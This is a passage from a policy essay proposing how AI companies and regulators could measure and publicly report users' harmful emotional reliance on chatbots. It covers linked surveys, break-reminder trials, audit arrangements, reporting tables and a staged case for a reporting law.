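Conversations may show a similar pattern. In the companion-app chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, signs of harm tended to appear where several behaviors recurred together, such as deferring to the chatbot, distress and having few other people to turn to. No single behavior accounted for them. This finding comes from only 12 chats. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against merging the behaviors into one "overreliance" score, because each may work differently. A company that publishes a combined count should therefore also publish each part of that count.

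### A linked survey

Logs can't show which of the 200 flagged users are harmed, so somebody has to ask them. A linked survey could work as follows:

1. The survey team draws a random sample of accounts active in a given month. It includes extra heavy users and gives their answers less weight in the totals.
2. It asks each person for consent to join their answers to their usage records, with one box for time stamps and another for labels from classifiers.
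3. It asks about control over use, sleep, work or school, and relationships.
4. It repeats the questions after three and twelve months, and includes people who have stopped using the assistant.
5. It publishes how many people it invited, how many answered and how many dropped out, by age and level of use.

The sample has to be large because harm is rare. If 3% of users are harmed, 1,000 respondents include only about 30 of them, and an estimate that the rule catches 40% of harmed users could be off by 18 percentage points. With 10,000 respondents, the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

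No existing scale is ready for this use, so clinicians would have to interview a few hundred respondents, including some low scorers, without knowing their scores. The survey team could then set a cut-off that matches the clinicians' judgments.

The questions also have to measure something other than the signs in the logs. Someone who overrides their limits will probably agree that they have tried to cut down and failed, so a scale built on such questions would make the rule look accurate almost by definition. Suh and colleagues left out the question about failing to cut down, and another about anxiety without access, because a different questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. A survey of pathological reliance should include both questions, but it should score loss of control separately from damage to sleep, work and friendships.

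Repeating the survey would show whether the signs come before the harm. Among people who had no impairment at the start, the team would compare how often flagged and unflagged users developed one within a year. Without this step, the team couldn't tell whether the rule only flags people who were already unwell.

People at risk may be the most likely to drop out. Of the 149 people Suh and colleagues could have followed up, 35 did not finish. Among those 35, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The dropouts were also younger and more impulsive. An AI company could at least check whether people who dropped out had been using the assistant more heavily, which an outside survey can't do.

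OpenAI has linked survey answers to usage records once, but Phang and colleagues could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people, because the analysis required users who spoke mostly English. Classifiers flagged loneliness and dependence more often in the conversations of people who considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey mostly asked people how they saw ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether their sleep or work had suffered.

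*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that regulators require large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use coincides with rising loneliness and less human contact across the population. A linked survey follows the same people, so it would give a clearer answer than population trends, which change for many other reasons.

### Experiments with break reminders

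A rule could predict impairment very well even if the assistant never caused any. Depression, for instance, can lead to both heavier use and impairment. Phang and colleagues said they knew too little about users to tell whether emotional conversations increased because of the model or events in people's lives.

A company could invite heavy users to a trial and show break reminders to a randomly chosen half of those who agree. Suppose that after three months the people with reminders use the assistant for 10 minutes less a day than the others and sleep 4 minutes longer. If the reminders affect sleep only by reducing use, each minute of reduced use adds 0.4 minutes of sleep. If the reminders hardly reduce use, the trial shows that they are weak but provides almost no evidence about whether use is harmful. The company should then test something stronger, such as a daily limit that is on by default.

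The trial could also test the combined rule. If cutting back helps the flagged users but not other heavy users, the rule identifies people whom the assistant is harming. If it helps both groups equally, the company could just use the time threshold instead.

OpenAI missed an early chance to run such a trial. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety researchers suggested break reminders for very long sessions after the March 2025 study with MIT, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea wasn't taken up again until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. A randomized test of the reminders would have answered the objection about rigor.

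Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This protects users but limits how well the results apply to everyone else, because people who volunteer may be more willing than others to cut back.

### What each audience would get

Earlier proposals, such as Steven Adler's for quarterly reports, leave most of the definitions open. The Georgetown Law brief calls for "real-time disclosure of safety data", which would allow no time to check the numbers. Quarterly reports would allow time for an audit and still be frequent enough to show the effects of a new model. OpenAI's Signals series shows that regular publication is feasible.

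The report below is one way to fill in the definitions. The public would get these statistics every quarter, except for the yearly survey:

| Statistic | Unit and period | Cut-off | Error figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent | Daily minutes at the 50th, 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of users active in the quarter | A session ends after 30 minutes of silence; inactive days count as zero | The same percentiles with a five-minute limit |
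| Escalation | Share of users active two quarters earlier | Weekly use at least doubles, exceeds seven hours and stays there for another quarter | Share of accounts deleted in between |
| Overridden limits | Share of users who set a limit, and their number, in the quarter | Past the limit on half of the days in a month | Share of limits that a parent set |
| Combined count | Share of users active two quarters earlier | Escalation and overridden limits in the same user | Share of flagged users who are impaired, and share of impaired users missed |
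| Crisis signals and emotional attachment | Users, conversations and messages in one fixed week; share of users flagged again after 4 and 12 weeks | The classifier's written definition | Sensitivity and specificity, for light and heavy users |
| Impairment | Share of users in the linked survey, once a year | A score fixed in advance | Response rate and margin of error |

Every row would give separate figures for users under 18, 18 to 24, 25 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 and over. The company would also state how often its age checks find that a declared age is wrong. To protect privacy, it would need to add noise to the figures for small groups or set a minimum group size for reporting.

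The regulator would get more detail, with a separate figure for each year of age from 13 to 17:

| Item | Unit and period | Cut-off | Error figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier tests | Users and conversations sampled each quarter | The threshold in use, plus a stricter and a looser one | Missed cases and false alarms at each threshold |
| Product changes | Difference in each public statistic between users with and without a new model, after four and twelve weeks | Every test on more than 10,000 users | Margin of error |
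| Adverse events | Deaths, suicide attempts and hospital stays reported to the company in the quarter | Use of the assistant in the previous 30 days | Share that investigators could confirm |

In April 2026, the American Medical Association called for mandatory reporting of adverse events from mental health chatbots (HIT Consultant, 2026). In medicine, an adverse event is a bad outcome after using a product, whether or not the product caused it. These reports could quickly alert a regulator to a new kind of harm, but they would be a poor measure of how common it is, because many families never learn what a relative told a chatbot.

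Approved researchers would work with individual records in a secure system:

| Data | Unit and period | Cut-off | Error figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | One coded record per user per week, for two years | None, so that researchers can test their own | Missing weeks marked |
| Labels | Number of flagged conversations per user per month | The classifier's raw score, where it has one | Sensitivity and specificity by age and level of use |
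| Survey | One record per consenting user at the start and after three and twelve months | Full answers instead of a pass or fail | Response rates by age and level of use |

These records would give adults' ages in five-year bands and minors' ages in years.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, proposes that AI companies build a shared system for such research, modeled on Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers. With a similar system, researchers could run the same analysis on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

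But the Center acknowledges that its plan depends on companies' willingness to take part. Today a researcher usually needs inside contacts to get access and may hesitate to publish an unflattering result. A law could remove much of this dependence on companies. The Georgetown brief also asks how many researchers' requests each company has refused and why, and the public report should include that number.

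The Center also suggests collecting chats that users donate, which needs no company's permission but attracts unusual users. Nguyen and colleagues point out that donated chats can contain sensitive details about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Tech Policy Press is therefore too optimistic when it argues that chatbot data is simpler to study than social media data because it concerns only the user.

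### Checking the figures and keeping them comparable

A regulator should choose the auditor and pay it with a levy on the companies, so the auditor doesn't depend on the company it checks. The auditor would recompute the time statistics from a sample of raw logs. It could also set up a few hundred test accounts, use them in known patterns, and see whether the company counts that use correctly.

Independent clinicians would check the classifier by reading conversations from consenting users, without seeing its labels, and working out how often it was wrong. A university or statistics office should run the linked survey, so that the company never learns what a particular user said about their marriage or job. Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute for AI research, has joined in recommending a trusted third-party evaluator for mental health chatbots. That evaluator would assess how well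 the chatbots perform, but it could also check statistics about users.

A company should publish its definitions before the first quarter they apply to and keep them fixed for a set period, such as three years. If it improves its classifier in the meantime, it should run both versions for at least a year. Suppose the old version flags 0.15% of users, and the new one flags 0.21% in the same week and 0.23% a quarter later. A reader given only the first and last figures would calculate a 53% rise, without knowing that the change of classifier caused most of it and that the rate under the new version rose only about 10%.

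A company that relies on a language model to sort conversations would have to keep that model running after withdrawing it from sale. Its error rates can still drift because people's language changes, so clinicians should measure them again each year on new conversations.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) already compares the replies of two versions of its default model on the same tests. A statistic about users needs to be comparable in the same way, with a consistent measure and a stated baseline.

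### The argument for making it compulsory

The case for a law rests on five claims:

1. Some people come to harm through their reliance on AI assistants, and there may be enough of them to matter for public health.
2. Usage records joined to surveys can show roughly how many there are and whether the number is changing.
3. Outsiders can't obtain equally good evidence without the companies.
4. The companies won't publish enough of it voluntarily.
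5. The benefits of publishing it outweigh the costs, including the cost to privacy.

Therefore, the law should require companies to publish it.

Court cases and case reports support the claim that some people are harmed, but they don't establish how many. The claim that outsiders need data from the companies is also sound, because donated chats and public surveys leave out most users.

Companies probably won't publish enough voluntarily. OpenAI appears to have published its estimates of distress once and never updated them. According to a summary in The Decoder, the company still treated returning users as a key measure of success after strengthening its safety measures. A company that publishes alone also risks bad headlines that its competitors avoid.

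The weakest claim is that the records can show how many people are harmed, because nobody has yet validated a combined rule for AI assistants. A law could deal with this in stages, first requiring companies to report time, escalation and overridden limits and to support a linked survey. The combined count would become compulsory only if the survey showed that the count reliably identified impaired users. In the United States, plain counts of use would also be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a rate of dependence.

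### Objections

Companies may stop measuring whatever they have to report. A law that covered only the figures a company already had would encourage this, so the law should name the statistics and require companies to calculate them. The problem is worse for the Georgetown brief's proposal that companies publish their internal research, because a company can avoid embarrassing results by never starting a study. Having a university run the survey and the main experiments would help, since the company couldn't cancel them.

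Companies may also tune their classifiers to make a figure look better. If a classifier catches 40% of cases instead of 80%, the raw rate falls by half, ignoring false alarms. Readers could detect this from the auditor's error rates and use the corrected rate instead. A company could also lower the combined count by making the setting for daily limits hard to find. If half of the 200 flagged users never set a limit as a result, the count would fall to 100 without anyone being better off. The report includes the number of people who set a limit so that readers can check for this.

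It is harder to prevent a company from steering conversations away from distress. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* warns that pushing such conversations off chatbots often moves people to places with less oversight and support. It favors giving developers incentives to improve their mental health support instead. This risk is a good reason not to set a target for the rate of crisis conversations, but a weaker reason not to publish the rate. A regulator could detect the steering if the linked survey found as much distress as before while the chats showed less.

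Companies that track crises carefully and report them honestly may look the most dangerous. If 0.15% of users are in crisis at each of two companies, and one company detects 80% of them while the other detects 40%, their raw rates are 0.12% and 0.06%, ignoring false alarms. The more careful company therefore seems twice as dangerous. Correcting for detection errors removes most of this gap, as would running the same classifier on both companies' data. Compulsory reporting also helps because all companies publish at the same time.

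Journalists and experts may misread small percentages. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of users showed possible heightened attachment, which Platformer turned into 1.2 million people "developing a potentially unhealthy bond". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same figure to support its claim that some users have, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence", which it describes in terms of craving, submission and self-deception. OpenAI's figure didn't measure any of these. If the company had also reported that, say, 15% of the flagged users were impaired, readers could have calculated that about 180,000 of the 1.2 million were, though some would still quote the larger number.

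Small companies would find the full report expensive. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $20 to complete the follow-up. At that rate, three rounds with 10,000 people would cost $600,000 before staff costs, which is little for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Smaller companies could instead publish only the time statistics and take part in a shared survey. This exemption should depend on total hours of use rather than revenue or number of users, because a small companion app may have very heavy users. An app with 500,000 people who use it for two hours a day has the same total use as an assistant with six million people who use it for ten minutes a day.
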